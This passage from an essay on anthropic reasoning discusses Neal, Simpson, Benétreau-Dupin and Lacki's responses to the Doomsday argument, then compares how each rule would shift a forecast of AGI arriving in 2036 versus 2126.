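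The multiplication works only if duplicates are rare, as Neal shows with an experiment. Between 1 and 20 subjects take part, with each number equally likely beforehand, and each subject tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that somebody got this sequence, twenty subjects become 7.4 times as likely as one. The sequence is so short that several subjects may get it, so each extra subject adds less to the chance that somebody does. The correct factor is 20, assuming that the experimenters recruited from a fixed pool, because you were twenty times as likely to be chosen for the larger experiment. You get this factor if you use your entire memory, which no other subject shares.

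In a large enough universe, whole lives would repeat as often as short runs of coin tosses. Every theory would then make it nearly certain that somebody has your memories, so no observation could favour one theory over another. Bostrom's narrowest reference class has the same problem. Neal avoids it by mostly considering universes too small to contain exact duplicates, and warns against pushing thought experiments to extremes. But many cosmologists think the universe may be infinite. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* asks whether there is any principled way to compare two hypotheses that each imply infinitely many experiences like ours.

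Duplicates wouldn't revive the Doomsday argument, because someone would have your memories whether humanity's future was long or short. They would be a bigger problem for the ordinary science we get our prior from.

Simpson illustrates a different objection with a lottery. You know that one draw in its history produced 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36, and you wonder how many draws there have been. You shouldn't infer that there were many, even though that would have made these exact numbers more likely to come up at some point, because any other draw would have served equally well as your example. In the same way, Simpson says, we shouldn't infer a large population from the improbability of our own memories and DNA. The comparison is fair if somebody else would have been asking the question had you never existed. Someone who accepts SIA denies that this person can take your place in the reasoning.

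### A set of priors

Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, doubts that Neal's method answers Gott, because Gott's forecast depends on the vague prior as well as on the assumption that we are typical. Even without that assumption, the vague prior still gives a forecast. For example, if we were sure of being in the first tenth of all humans, and equally likely to be anywhere within it, the median total would be 20 times our birth rank instead of twice. That would be 2.3 trillion humans, even though the vague prior is meant to express ignorance about the scale of the total.

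Benétreau-Dupin proposes that someone who knows nothing about N, the total number of humans who will ever live, should hold a set of priors instead of one, and should assert only what holds under every prior in the set. His set contains priors proportional to 1/N^γ for every γ greater than 1. He claims that as γ approaches 1, the 95% upper limit on N grows without bound, so the set gives no forecast.

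His own formulas contradict this. With any of these priors, the chance that the total exceeds x is (r/x)^γ, where r is our rank, so the 95% limit is r × 20^(1/γ). When γ is 2, the limit is about 4.5 times our rank. As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 20 times our rank, not infinity. So every prior in the set gives at least 95% confidence that there will be no more than about 2.3 trillion humans, which is the limit that Gott's rule gives.

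A larger set of priors restores the conclusion. Benétreau-Dupin sees no reason to exclude any prior that steadily decreases towards zero, and some of these stay nearly flat up to an enormous maximum. If the maximum is 10¹⁵ humans, the 95% limit is about 6 × 10¹⁴, and if it is 10²⁰, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁹. Since we can always choose a higher maximum, the larger set gives no upper limit.

It gives no useful lower limit either. The chance of an end within a century is near zero under the flattest priors and near 100% under the steepest. This range may accurately describe complete ignorance, but it can make decisions difficult. One rule for such sets, which Benétreau-Dupin quotes from the philosopher James Joyce, requires us to prefer an action only when it is better under every prior in the set. With a range this wide, the rule might never require us to spend anything on preventing extinction.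 Our place in the order of births is a single observation, so to narrow the range further we would need the ordinary evidence about risks that Gott's rule leaves out.

### Noonday and the lone observer

Lacki begins with a parable about a teacher who applies the Copernican principle to the middle of history. With 109 billion people born so far, we would be at the exact centre if another 109 billion were still to come. The teacher reasons that we aren't at the centre of anything, and so declares with 95% confidence that the number of future births isn't between 98 and 119 billion (more exactly, 99 and 120 billion). That allows for an endless future or none at all.

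This Noonday argument is as valid as Gott's. Gott leaves out the first and last fortieths of history, and the teacher leaves out the middle twentieth. Each excludes 5% of the possible positions, and we could exclude any other 5% instead. So the Doomsday argument can't depend on the idea that living near the beginning or the end would be strange.

According to Lacki, the argument gets its force from the likelihood of holding any particular position among N people. Whether the position is first, last or in the middle, that likelihood is 1/N, so it shrinks as the population grows. But if this is a good reason to doubt that there will be many people in future, it is also a reason to doubt that there are many now. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning favours solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. Solipsism makes your own position 117 billion times as likely as a history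 of 117 billion people does. Someone who had given solipsism a one-in-a-million chance would end up favouring it at odds of 117,000 to 1.

A defender of SSA could say that a lone observer might have led any of countless lives, so solipsism also makes it very unlikely that this observer would lead your life. Lacki's solution is similar. He divides each theory into fully specific accounts of what happens in the world, without using "I" or "now". Evidence counts against a theory by ruling out some of these accounts.

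Suppose an outsider draws one name at random from a list, in order of birth, of all humans who will ever live. If the list has 200 trillion names, the draw rules out all but one of 200 trillion possible results. If it has 200 billion, the draw rules out far fewer, so a low number favours the shorter list. But learning your own place in the order of births doesn't rule out any possibilities in this way, because you and everyone else belong to the same history. Lacki concludes that a Doomsday argument can work for an outsider but not for a human who applies it to herself.

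He still has to explain how we should reason when we don't know where we are in a large universe. He gives each possible location a weight, which changes as we learn more, and describes the weights as a probabilistic reference class. His method therefore still uses reference classes, but our position no longer counts directly for or against a theory about the world.

### What would be left of an AI estimate

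To compare the rules, suppose ordinary evidence makes AGI equally likely to arrive in 2036 or 2126, and we ask whether our position in the reference class should change these odds. About 119 billion people will have been born before AGI if it comes in 2036, and 131 billion if in 2126. If the class includes everyone born before AGI, we are a little more typical with the earlier date, and the chance of 2036 rises to 52%. If the class includes only people born since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, it has about 9 billion members so far, and the chance of 2036 rises to 68%.

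| Rule | Chance that AGI arrives in 2036 |
|---|---|
| Simpson: any class not chosen for a recent start | 52% with everyone born before AGI |
| Leslie: any class, with an adjusted prior | 52%, if we start from everyone born before AGI |
| *Observation Selection Theory*: any class between the two limits | 50% if it contains only people in our situation; more if it is wider |
| SIA | 50% |
| Neal: all evidence except "I" and "now" | 50% |
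| Benétreau-Dupin: a set of priors | No single figure, unless we trust the even odds |
| Lacki: specific accounts of the world | 50% |

Only a class with a recent start changes the odds much. Simpson rules out such classes, and Leslie's adjustment removes their effect on the odds. Bostrom's limits are loose enough that someone might still defend the 68% figure, but they would have to identify a relevant difference between people born in 1955 and people born in 1957.

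SIA weakens estimates like Turchin's, which count the years of AI research, more than this table suggests. Gott's rule gives a median of 2096 from a 1956 start by combining the vague prior with the assumption that we live at a random moment of the wait. Applying SIA to those moments cancels the effect of that assumption and leaves only the vague prior. The median then depends on the longest wait we allow, and is about 2220 for a limit of a thousand years and about 2790 for ten thousand.

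Davidson's model doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the present year being chosen at random. None of these rules would change its estimates or help us choose its start year and first-trial probability.
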